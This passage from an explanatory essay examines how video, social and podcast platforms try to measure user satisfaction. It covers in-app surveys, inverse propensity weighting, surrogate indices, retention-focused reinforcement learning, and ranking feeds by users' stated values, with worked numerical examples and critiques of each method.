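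The panel can appear only after the user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This keeps people from rating videos they have barely seen, but it also means Kuaishou never asks about the videos people swipe away after two seconds, which are probably among the ones they like least. The model has to extrapolate to those videos from answers about videos people watched for longer.

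Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of video views, because questions interrupt people, and fewer than 2% of the questionnaires get a response. Multiplying the two gives

0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001

or fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watches 100 videos a day will see a questionnaire about every other day and answer less than once in 100 days.

An app with a billion views a day could still collect up to 100,000 answers daily, which is plenty for learning that people dislike a particular kind of scam. But one person gives only three or four answers in a year of heavy use, so the answers are much less useful for learning that person's tastes. The model has to predict a user's satisfaction almost entirely from other people's answers and that user's own behaviour. If engineers simply mixed the survey answers with the far more plentiful behavioural data, the answers would hardly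 affect the model.

### People who don't answer

Users who answer also differ from those who don't. *USM* (2024), which describes a survey model for another video recommender, calls this response bias. Users in its survey say whether they like a video, dislike it or neither. A model trained only on the replies learns the probability that someone likes the video given that they answered, but the platform needs the probability for everyone it asked.

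Suppose a video app shows its question 10,000 times to enthusiasts and 10,000 times to casual users.

| | Response rate | Answers | Satisfied answers | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 3% | 300 | 240 (80%) | 33.3 |
| Casual users | 0.5% | 50 | 20 (40%) | 200 |

Of the 350 answers, 260 are positive, so the app appears to satisfy 74% of the people it asked. But the two groups are equally large, and if the answers are typical of each group, the correct figure is halfway between 80% and 40%, or 60%. The app can recover it by weighting each answer by one divided by the probability of getting it. An answer from a casual user then stands for 200 people and one from an enthusiast for 33.3:

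(240 × 33.3 + 20 × 200) / 20,000 = 60%

Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. A real platform doesn't know the response rates in advance, so it has to estimate them. *USM* estimates them with an extra model output that uses features of the user and the video to predict whether the user will submit the survey after watching. To get enough data, it pools submissions from several surveys, including ones about sexual and inappropriate content.

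After the correction, fifty casual users account for half of the result, so the 350 weighted answers are only about as precise as 171 unweighted ones.

It also works only if satisfied and dissatisfied people within a group are equally likely to answer. Suppose that satisfied casual users respond at a rate of 0.8% and dissatisfied ones at 0.3%. If 40% of the group is satisfied, the app gets 32 positive answers and 18 negative ones. That is still 50 answers, so the response rate and the weights stay the same, but the group now looks 64% satisfied, and the weighted total comes to 72% instead of 60%. The platform couldn't detect this error from the data it has. It would have to get answers from people who normally ignore the question, for instance by paying a random sample of them.

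### Keeping scarce answers from being swamped

EASQ's main technical idea is to give the survey answers their own part of the model. Let x be the features of a user and a video. The main model multiplies them by a large table of parameters W₀ to get a representation h = W₀x, from which it predicts behaviour. EASQ adds a second, much smaller calculation,

h′ = BAx

where A and B are narrow tables. This technique, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), saves a great many parameters. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million parameters, whereas A and B with a width of 8 contain 16,000 between them. A small part needs fewer examples to train.

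Separate groups of small networks turn the sum h + h′ into a behaviour score y and a satisfaction score s. Training on behaviour holds h′ fixed, so billions of clicks and watch times can't overwrite what the survey part has learned. Training on survey answers holds h fixed, which keeps a few odd answers from destabilising the main model.

The survey part trains on pairs of videos, one with a better answer than the other. If their satisfaction scores are s⁺ and s⁻, the loss for the pair is

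survey loss = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and shrinks as the video with the better answer pulls ahead. Li and colleagues don't explain whether both videos in a pair have to come from the same user. This matters, because few users answer often enough to supply a pair. If the videos come from different people, the model may partly be learning which users are easily satisfied.

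So far the survey answers have improved a satisfaction score that the app doesn't use for ranking. Kuaishou ranks by the main score y, and a third loss lets the answers change it:

preference loss = −log σ(β × [log(y⁺/s⁺) − log(y⁻/s⁻)])

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the main scores of the two videos, and β is 0.1. The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on people's choices between two answers. Where this formula uses s, DPO uses a frozen copy of the model from before this training, to keep the model from drifting too far from it. Kuaishou's model updates continuously, so a frozen copy would soon be out of date, and Li and colleagues use the current survey network instead.

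Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and one video satisfied a user while another didn't. The main model ranks the two in the wrong order, with y⁺ = 0.2 and y⁻ = 0.4, while the survey network ranks them correctly, with s⁺ = 0.4 and s⁻ = 0.2. The expression in square brackets is log 0.5 − log 2 = −1.39, and the loss is 0.76. If training brings the main model's scores to 0.4 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.69. If those scores then move to 0.6 and 0.1, the loss falls further, to 0.64. Training therefore does more than make the main model copy the survey network, since the loss keeps falling after the two agree.

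With β this small, the survey network, or "anchor", has less influence on the preference loss than its place in the formula suggests. If it had scored the two videos in the example equally, the push on the main model would have been only about 3% weaker. Nearly all of the push comes from the users' answers, which determine which video counts as better.

The full training objective is

total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × survey loss + λ₂ × preference loss

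Raising λ₂ improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse. When Li and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing the LoRA part worsened the results most, which supports their view that scarce answers need protection.

### What happened when Kuaishou used it

Li and colleagues first tested whether EASQ could rank videos that people called satisfying above ones they didn't. In one part of the app, EASQ put a satisfying video first 47.7% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the best earlier method. In another part, the figures were 51.1% and 48.1%. The researchers then ran a seven-day live experiment in both parts of the app, on 5.1% of the traffic.

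| Change compared with the existing system | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Comments | +0.18% | +0.98% |
| Forwards | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |

These gains are small, though on a large app even a small gain affects many people. If the figures are relative changes and 60% of answers were positive before, the larger gain would raise that share to 60.6%.

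Every measure moved in the direction Kuaishou wanted, so the company didn't have to give up watch time to raise satisfaction. That makes a system like this easy to adopt, but it also makes the experiment a poor test of whether surveys correct the faults of engagement. The correction would show most clearly where surveys and engagement conflict, for example if people watched less and were happier with what they saw. A model that had only become better at predicting what people watch might produce similar results. The largest gain was in forwards, which isn't clearly an improvement, since workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that posts people share a lot tend to be of lower quality.

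The proportion of questionnaires that drew a positive or negative answer also rose by 1.6 to 1.7%, so a different mix of people may have been answering, which alone could shift satisfaction by a fraction of a percent. Li and colleagues say the gains reflect "sustained user value" rather than short-term optimisation, but a week is too short to establish this. Facebook users with fewer quality terms in their feed were more active after a month but less active after two years.

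Kuaishou also used satisfaction both to train the model and to judge the result. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook instead trained a model to predict dislike from light negative feedback, such as tapping the X in the corner of a post, and used surveys only to check the outcome. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%. This is stronger evidence of a real improvement than Kuaishou's result, because the model could not have learned the quirks of the survey.

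### How accurate the predictions are

One platform reported to the workshop a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Predictions this weak are poor guides to individual cases, but they can still be worth using, at least until a platform selects so heavily for high scores that prediction errors largely determine which videos it shows. Suppose half of all answers are "satisfied". A video whose predicted satisfaction is one standard deviation above average would then satisfy its viewer about 60% of the time, and one that is a standard deviation below average about 40% of the time. A feed that replaced 100 of the lower-scoring videos with 100 of the higher-scoring ones would therefore contain about 20 more that satisfied the viewer.

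Part of the problem is that the answers are noisy, as answers about mood are. If two answers by the same person about the same video correlated at only 0.5, even a perfect model of their settled opinion would correlate with a single answer at no more than √0.5, or about 0.7, which is still well above 0.2. Several platforms found that the same model's performance varied between users and between types of content, such as cats and politics, so a company may need to run extra surveys where its predictions are worst.

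### Checking answers against behaviour

Before training on the answers, Li and colleagues checked that they were meaningful. Users engaged more than their own average with videos they marked "satisfied" and less than their average with those they marked "dissatisfied". Li and colleagues call this convergent validity, which means agreement between two measures that should be related, and conclude that the answers are reliable enough to learn from.

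The check does rule out some failures, such as people tapping at random to clear the panel off the screen, because random answers wouldn't match what they watched. But Kuaishou introduced the survey because behaviour is a noisy and biased sign of satisfaction. Agreement with behaviour therefore can't show that the survey corrects the bias, and a survey that agreed perfectly would add no information beyond the behaviour data.

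An invented set of 100 answers makes the difficulty easier to see:

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Watched to the end | 50 | 15 |
| Left early | 10 | 25 |

These answers would pass the check easily, since people finished 83% of the videos that satisfied them and 38% of those that didn't. A platform could ignore the survey, count finished videos as satisfying and unfinished ones as unsatisfying, and be right about 75 out of 100 videos. The survey adds information only about the other 25, such as the 15 that people finished but didn't find satisfying. A model is also most likely to get those 25 wrong, because it has few answers to learn from and predicts largely from behaviour.

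A better check would concentrate on these disagreements. Kuaishou could ask people who finished a video but called it unsatisfying whether, a week later, they would want more like it. It could also compare the answers with something other than engagement. Facebook did this in 2019 with a survey about comment quality, and found that better-rated comments scored lower on separate measures of bullying and incivility. Retention, which many companies would use for this comparison, is still a measure of behaviour, though of a less impulsive kind.

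### From a good video to a good life

Kuaishou's question is based on the theory of experienced utility, according to which the best way to find out how an experience feels is to ask the person having it. Li and colleagues distinguish the answers from users' long-term interests and from their values. An answer of "satisfied" therefore means that the video was good to watch, which for a hedonist is a small part of a good life. Users answer with one tap while the video is still playing, so their answers aren't the considered judgements that Christiano had in mind.

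Some of what matters about a video becomes clear only later. The user from the earlier examples might enjoy the film on bicycle repair, tap "satisfied", and learn that its advice was wrong only a month later, when her tyre goes flat on the way to an interview. Other effects come from watching several videos in a row. If she can't sleep and watches twelve five-minute clips at one in the morning, she may truthfully say that each one satisfied her. The model then receives twelve positive labels, none of which reflects the hour of sleep she lost by watching them all. Her answers also don't show what else she might have done with her time, such as ringing her friend earlier in the evening.

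Questions about longer periods can cover these things. Cunningham and colleagues report a suggestion that surveys about a whole session could bridge the gap between single items and broad measures such as well-being. YouTube has asked people whether their homepage that day had too many clickbait videos or too few from new channels. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell suggest showing people a summary of what they watched over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and asking how happy they are with it. Vendrov and Nixon would let users respond to a summary like this by setting how they want to divide their time between, say, politics, sport and education. A platform could use the answers to change how much comedy it shows someone, or how late at night it keeps suggesting clips, but it would need another signal to choose which comedy to show.

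## Predicting long-term satisfaction from short-term behaviour

Questions about a whole month are answered too rarely to guide daily ranking, so researchers also look for early behaviour that predicts later outcomes. When they write about long-term satisfaction, they usually mean retention. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, concede that a good long-term experience has no settled definition, and study one aspect of it, whether people revisit the platform. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, call retention the ultimate goal and say that it reflects satisfaction. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024) gives whether a user is active a year from now as an example of a long-term reward.

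The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) uses a similar phrase differently, to mean what users want when they think carefully about the future. It treats regret and a reported loss of self-control as signs that a platform is failing its users. By this standard, someone who opens an app every night but regrets it the next morning gets little long-term value from it, even though their retention is excellent.

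Even retention is hard to measure in time to act on it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts from three days to three months. The companies care about results over quarters and years, so they extrapolate from these shorter experiments.

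### When early results mislead

Extrapolation can go badly wrong. YouTube's tabloid videos and Facebook's quality terms are among the cases that Cunningham and colleagues and Sigerson and colleagues list in which the early and late results pointed in different directions:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone (2012) | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
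| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality terms for a random group | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |

In the Facebook group with fewer quality terms, the biggest effect came from switching off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. Such effects take time, and an experiment at Bing suggests this is because people change a habit only after several bad experiences. Microsoft deliberately made some users' search results worse. Those users had to rewrite their queries more often to finish the same task, which looks like extra activity in the logs, but they gradually lost confidence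 in Bing and came back less often. A short test ends before users have had enough bad experiences to change their habits.

Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and overrepresented in the published literature because they make better stories. For 200 experiments, Netflix compared the decision it would have made after two weeks with the one it would have made after two months, and the two matched in 95% of cases. Microsoft looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

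This is reassuring for ordinary changes, such as a new button, but less so for changes meant to improve people's lives. A two-month comparison would have missed Facebook's reversal if it came later, and very few experiments run for two years. Teams also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the long experiments that exist aren't typical. Content quality is also one of the three areas where Sigerson and colleagues say reversals are more common, along with pricing and aggressive monetisation in games.

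More often an effect keeps its direction but changes in size. At the workshop, participants said that the effect of a ranking change on a social network's daily active users has a half-life of around a month, meaning that it takes that long to reach half its final size. If it grows along a simple exponential curve, a two-week test captures only

1 − 0.5^(14/30) = 28%

of the final effect, and a measured gain of 0.05% would eventually become about 0.18%. Novelty can work the other way. When Pinterest tested badges, daily active users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run.

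### Building a surrogate index

Doctors testing a cancer drug have a similar problem. They want to know whether patients live longer, but they can measure tumour size much sooner, so tumour size serves as a surrogate for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one number.

A platform begins by choosing the long-term outcome and some candidate behaviours. Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, wanted to predict which occasional visitors to a platform with billions of users would become frequent ones. Their candidates included how varied a person's viewing was, how often they returned to the same item, whether they finished what they started, and how many topics they kept coming back to. One measure of variety is entropy,

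diversity = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a person's viewing that goes to topic i. Someone who divides their time equally between two topics scores 0.69, and someone who divides it between five scores 1.61.

The next step is to find out which behaviours predict the outcome. Wang and colleagues compared occasional visitors who became frequent visitors with those who didn't. Because everyone had started out visiting rarely, the results couldn't simply reflect heavy users remaining heavy users. Of the 2 million occasional visitors, only about 2.3%, or 46,000, visited frequently five months later. Over a longer window of ten months, the median time to become a frequent visitor was 14 weeks. More varied viewing was one of the behaviours that predicted more visits. Participants in the earlier workshop on ranking signals told Cunningham and colleagues that actions showing effort and intent,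 such as a long comment, a bookmark or a decision to follow an author, tend to matter more for retention than a quick like.

The platform then weights the behaviours by how well they predict the outcome. Suppose a video app wants to predict how many days a person will use it in their sixth month, and its logs give

index = 5 + 0.5 × hours watched in week one + 0.4 × topics watched in week one

In a one-week experiment, a new ranking raises viewing by 0.4 hours and variety by 0.5 topics. From that week's results, the company estimates a long-term effect of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 extra days in month six.

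A platform can use the index to choose between finished designs, or it can train the recommender to raise the index. Wang and colleagues took the second approach, adding the chosen behaviours to the reward of a working recommender. They report that this improved the long-term experience, as they define it, in live experiments.

### How the index can go wrong

The index gives the right answer only if the new ranking affects the long-term outcome solely through the behaviours in the index. Among people with the same background and the same surrogates, it must then make no difference which feed they had:

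E[outcome | surrogates, background, new feed] = E[outcome | surrogates, background, old feed]

Suppose the new ranking got some of its extra viewing from misleading thumbnails. People watched the clips to the end, waiting for the promised scene, and trusted the app less afterwards. If the loss of trust lowers the month-six figure by 0.6 days, the true effect is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 days. The index doesn't include trust, so the company launches a change that drives people away. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

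The weights can also be wrong. Someone who has just retired has more free time, so they watch more, explore more topics and open the app more often. Weights estimated from the logs then overstate the effect of an extra hour or topic. If the true weights were both 0.1, the new ranking would add 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 days through these behaviours, less than a quarter of the estimate. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service, in which methods based on ordinary logs often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

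Permanent changes, such as a new ranking, cause a further problem because, unlike a drug given once, they keep affecting people long after week one. A new ranking might show users the best cookery videos first and have none left by week twenty, which their behaviour in week one would not reveal. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* adapts the method to continuing treatments, and the adapted method outperformed earlier approaches on two WeChat experiments with more than a million users each.

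Companies can also make an index unreliable by acting on it. One participant at the 2026 workshop gave the example of a platform that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did in the old data.

A platform can't detect these failures from the data it would normally use. One dataset records which feed people had and what they did early on, while another records early behaviour and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues point out that no pattern in such data could contradict the surrogacy assumption. Testing it requires a long experiment that records the feed, early behaviour and long-term outcome for the same people.

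Athey and colleagues had such an experiment, a job-training programme in California with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they came close to the true effect, and the standard errors of the estimated effect on employment were 35% smaller than with the nine-year results. The surrogates included earlier measurements of employment itself, so the case is similar to predicting a platform's future visits from past visits, but not to predicting flourishing from clicks.

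Practitioners also favour this simple version. At the workshop they agreed that it is often hard to beat the "autosurrogate", the short-term value of the same measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. Managers stop trusting an index when nobody can explain why it went up. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that Netflix does better overall with many quick tests than with fewer slow ones, even though some quick results are wrong. That makes sense when a mistake only reduces viewing time a little, but the argument is weaker when the mistake harms people and nobody rechecks the result.

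Platforms that have run many long experiments can learn the weights from those instead of from logs, and participants preferred this where possible. But luck can create a false relationship between early and late effects. If one group happens to contain keener users, its early and late figures will both be high, even if the change being tested did nothing. Platforms can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves and comparing the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other, because the same luck won't occur in both. An index with five components needs at least five long experiments, preferably testing similar kinds of changes, and many companies have too few.

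### Training for rewards that come later

Reinforcement learning takes a more ambitious approach. A system learns by trial and error to choose actions that lead to high rewards over time, including rewards that come much later. In a recommender, an action might be showing a particular podcast, and the reward might be a day on which the user listens. The system tries to maximise the discounted sum

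r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If every reward is 1, the sum is 1/(1 − γ), so a system with γ = 0.9 looks about ten steps ahead. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, note that two earlier recommenders used values of 0.4 and 0.9 with one recommendation per step. They therefore planned about two and ten recommendations ahead, which isn't long-term by most people's standards. To look 60 days ahead with one step per day, γ has to be 59/60.

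The system needs to estimate each item's Q-value, which is the expected sum of future rewards if the system shows that item now and then follows its current policy. If the estimates were correct, always choosing the item with the highest Q-value would be at least as good as the current policy.

Long-term satisfaction is hard to predict because the outcome may take two months to appear and, as with life satisfaction, it is difficult to tell which recommendations contributed to it. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects someone's lifetime health. They tried to distinguish two podcast recommendation policies by users' total podcast listening over the following 60 days. One policy was much better at getting people to return to the recommended shows, but even with 2,560,000 recommendations, they couldn't tell the policies apart by total listening.

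### Podcasts people return to

Spotify's solution was to predict a smaller quantity. It scores a podcast that the user hasn't heard before by

score = P(user listens) × (1 + expected days they return to it over the next two months)

If someone would try a comedy podcast with probability 0.10 and then return to it on 2 days, it scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.30, counting the first day. A bicycle repair podcast that they would try with probability 0.06 and return to on 9 days scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.60, so Spotify recommends the repair podcast even though they are less likely to play it.

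The formula leaves out everything else the person listens to, which removes most of the noise. It also lets Spotify learn from everyone who discovered a podcast anywhere in the app, such as through search. In the comparison of the two policies, the simple method's standard error was more than 350 times that of Spotify's method. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the simple method would need more than 120,000 times as much data to be as precise.

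Spotify needs less of this data because it makes some assumptions. One is that recommending a podcast doesn't change how much people listen to other things, which Maystre and colleagues say is probably false. Another, a version of surrogacy, is that once someone has listened to a podcast, how they found it doesn't affect how often they return to it. They tested this and found that predictions trained on discoveries from across the app closely matched how often people returned to podcasts they had found through a banner on the home screen.

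In that test, each user in 12 markets got one banner recommendation, chosen from up to 74 shows exclusive to Spotify. Among the 63% of users whom the choice of policy could affect, the long-term policy led to fewer first listens than the old one, but people spent 81% more minutes with the recommended show over 60 days. The median also rose by more than 80%, so the gain didn't come from just a few heavy listeners.

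The 81% applies only to the recommended show. A nine-week experiment with a whole row of recommendations gives a better idea of the overall effect. Podcast listening in the eighth week was 1.7% higher, and 5.4% more users found a show that they listened to on at least three days and for at least two hours. The gain in listening grew over many weeks, so an early measurement would have understated it.

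This is the strongest of the industrial results, because the researchers measured the outcome they trained for and checked an assumption the method depends on. Returning to a particular podcast is also more deliberate than watching whatever comes next, so it is better evidence that someone values the show. Maystre and colleagues still claim more than their data show when they call the result long-term satisfaction, because they measured listening, and the extra podcasts may have replaced music, a conversation or sleep.

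### Bringing people back sooner

Kuaishou trained for retention more directly. Each time a user asks for more videos, it ranks videos by a weighted combination of eight predictions, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. In the system that Cai and colleagues describe, reinforcement learning sets the weights for each request. This automates the choice of weights, for which the workshop on ranking signals found no agreed method.

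The system tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where each T is the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. With γ = 0.95, it looks about 20 sessions ahead.

Return times are noisy, because a user may stay away for an exam or a family wedding. Cai and colleagues therefore divide each return time by its predicted value, so a user expected back in 10 hours who returns in 8 counts as 0.8. They also train separate systems for very active and less active users, because the very active ones would otherwise dominate the data. Since return times arrive hours or days late, they add rewards for watch time and interactions, which are available immediately, so the system still trains partly on engagement.

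In a live experiment, Cai and colleagues compared it with a standard method of searching for good weights. After 100 days, users opened the app 0.45% more often than under the standard method, and 0.2% more people used it each day. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seven-day retention was 0.063% higher. The effect on each person is small, since someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time every 22 days. But a 0.2% increase would give an app with 300 million daily users another 600,000.

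The experiment shows that a company can increase retention by training for it. It doesn't show that users were better off, and they may not have been, because the objective rewards any shorter return time. Someone who closes the app at 11 p.m. and opens it at 7 a.m. has a return time of eight hours. If they wake at 3 a.m. and start scrolling, the return time falls to four hours, which counts as an improvement. A weekend spent with friends and away from the app counts as a worse result. The system could also shorten return times by making people want the app more, rather than by serving what they already want.

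Later work mostly improves the forecasting. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) drops the assumption of perfect surrogates and uses imperfect early indicators of the delayed reward. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Meta now uses past experiments to build a model that predicts the long-term effects of new ones. Better forecasts make it more important to choose the right outcome to predict, because a company that predicts retention accurately will get more of it, whether or not retention is good for users.

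### Whether coming back shows benefit

The best argument for using retention as a measure is that people stop using products that don't serve them. Opening an app is more deliberate than clicking on something already on the screen, and a user who has been disappointed by clickbait for months has had time to notice. YouTube's tabloid videos and Bing's worse search results fit this argument, since both raised engagement in the short run but were worse for users and eventually for the company.

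But coming back shows at most that people expect to get more from the app than from the alternatives, not how much more. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-self model, users keep returning when a session's value to their reflective self falls from 4 to 1, and leave only when it falls below zero. Retention could therefore stay the same while most of the benefit disappeared.

People may also return against their own wishes. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to spend less time on social media and a few other apps for three weeks. These participants kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use had been partly habit. Others got a tool that let them set daily limits, which cut their use by about 16% without any payment. People who already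 used their phones only as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set a limit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

The figure depends on the model, and the participants were volunteers during the first months of the pandemic. It is for time spent rather than visits, so we can't infer from it how many visits people would rather not have made. By the same estimate, more than two thirds of use doesn't come from self-control problems, which is a good reason not to treat all retention as addiction. But the finding undermines the assumption that people would stop if they wanted to. A system trained for retention gets the same reward whether the user is glad of a visit or had tried to prevent it.

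Even people with perfect self-control can be stuck on a platform because others use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. If other students stayed, the average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave and the average Instagram user $47. But users would on average have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

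Both answers are reasonable, because a student who leaves alone misses more jokes and party invitations than one who leaves along with everyone else. The other answer suggests that much of the $59 was compensation for being left out, which happens only because everyone else is still on TikTok. An economist who looked only at the $59 would miss this and conclude that TikTok greatly benefits its users. The study covers students and a short break, so it doesn't show that most users everywhere want these platforms gone, but it does show that a platform can have loyal users who would prefer it not to exist.

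An ordinary experiment can't detect such a trap, because it changes the feed for some users while their friends stay on the platform. Retention is still a better target than clicks, since clickbait eventually lowers it. But retention is a flawed measure of welfare, because users may stay out of habit or fear of being left out rather than enjoyment.

### Predicting an answer instead of a visit

The surrogate method can also use long-term outcomes other than visits. Six months after an experiment began, a platform could ask a random sample of users whether they regret the time they spent on the platform, and look for early behaviour that predicts their answers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends external surveys of regret to check whether a platform serves people's long-term preferences. It accepts predicted answers as a reasonable alternative for users who weren't surveyed.

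For life satisfaction, a broader outcome than regret about an app, the method would look much more precise than it is. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate index can have very narrow error margins, especially when the early behaviours explain little of the outcome. Suppose behaviour in the first week explains 1% of the variation in life satisfaction. The standard deviation of the index is then only a tenth of that of people's answers about life satisfaction, so a test for an effect of 0.01 standard deviations in life satisfaction appears to need 1,570 people in each group instead of 157,000.

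The hundredfold saving depends entirely on the surrogacy assumption. If the new feed makes people sleep an hour less, and the index doesn't include sleep, surveying more people in the first week won't reveal the mistake. To find it, the platform would need to keep a long-running holdout and survey people about their lives, which takes the full 157,000 answers from each group.

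## Ranking by stated values and described wishes

With surveys and surrogates, a platform infers from past data which posts are good for a user. It could instead ask users what matters to them and look for posts that fit the answer. This used to be impractical because somebody would have had to compare every post with each user's answer. A large language model can now make the comparison from a written definition, without training examples from that user. Some of these systems use a person's values in life, and others use a description of the feed they want.

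### From a questionnaire to a ranking

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses the same 19 values as the study that found X's feed at odds with what many of its users care about. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

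The system first assigns a weight to each value. In one version, the weights come from a 57-item questionnaire about what is important to the user. In another, the user sets a slider for each value, from −1 (show me less of this) to 1 (show me more) in steps of 0.25.

The system then sends each post, with its pictures and links, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with definitions of the values and two examples that the researchers labelled by hand. The model rates how strongly the post supports each value, from 0 to 6. A post that attacks a value gets a 0 for it, the same as a post that has nothing to do with it. The post's score is

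score = w₁ × label₁ + w₂ × label₂ + … + w₁₉ × label₁₉

where the w's are the user's weights. The system sorts the posts by score and keeps X's order for ties. The formula is an ordinary value model with labels in place of predicted clicks and likes.

Suppose the user who lost her job sets four sliders and leaves the rest at zero. The labels here are invented.

| Post | Caring (weight 1) | Achievement (0.25) | Independent actions (0.75) | Pleasure (−0.5) | Score |
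|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip clip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −2.50 |
| Friend's post about a new job | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3.75 |
| Film on bicycle repair | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4.50 |

The film comes first and the clip last. Now suppose she is tired of strangers boasting about promotions and moves the achievement slider to −1. The friend's post falls to −3.75, below the gossip clip, even though she would want to hear her friend's news. This happens because the labels cover a post's content but not its author.

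Adding up labels also favours posts that express a lot of values. A silly joke that expresses none of them scores zero, so any post with a positive score ranks above it. When people could set all 19 sliders, their feeds expressed the whole range of values more strongly than feeds ranked by X did. Someone who opens the app to relax might find such a feed tiring.

### Whether people recognise their own values

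In March 2025, the researchers tested the questionnaire version on 141 American X users. A browser extension collected posts from each person's For You feed. In each of four rounds, the system ranked up to about 270 of these posts by one of the person's most important values and showed the top 20 next to the top 20 in X's order. Participants had to say which of the two unlabeled feeds contained more content reflecting that value.

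Participants picked the right feed in 76.1% of rounds, and 37% of them were right all four times, compared with about 6% if everyone had guessed. Because guessing is right half the time, they recognised the value in only about 52% of rounds, assuming they guessed in the rest. Some values were much easier to recognise than others. Participants picked the right feed 90% of the time for caring but only 47% of the time for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others.

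In July, another 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider identified their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. On the same assumption about guessing, the second group recognised their feed, rather than guessed, in about 23% of rounds. The formula may have applied their settings correctly, since a mixture of five values is hard to see in 20 posts. But people can't easily correct settings when they can't see the effects.

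The experiments show that ranking by a stated value can noticeably change a feed, but the researchers didn't ask people whether they would rather read the changed feed.

### When readers disagree about a post

The quality of the ranking depends on the labels, and people disagree about what the labels should be. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 people rate 30 posts each for the 19 values. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it strongly expressed equality and didn't express tradition. Some also saw it as a reminder to be humble about judging people, while others saw little humility in it. Overall, people agreed little with one another, and an off-the-shelf GPT model's ratings agreed with theirs even less.

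*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses the same ratings but reaches a more favourable conclusion. GPT-4o's labels differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. The two findings are compatible because an average can be a rating that hardly anyone gave. If three people rate a post's humility at 0, 3 and 6, a label of 3 matches the average exactly but is three points off for two of them. People setting up their own feeds need labels that match their own reading of a post.

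Errors of this size can change a ranking. For caring, GPT-4o missed the average by 1.31 points, more than the 0.75 points between the film and the friend's post in the example. The order of those two posts is therefore unreliable, though the gossip clip is far enough behind to stay last. GPT-4o is now an old model and a newer one may do better, but no single set of labels can suit readers who disagree. People also disagree about the values in other kinds of text. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), pairs of people chose the main value in short Russian texts from a list of ten and agreed only 62.4% of the time.

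Epstein and colleagues therefore have each user rate a small number of carefully chosen posts, then adjust the labels to that user. People agreed with the adjusted labels more than with one another (the rank correlation was 66% higher). However, users have to do more work before the feed improves.

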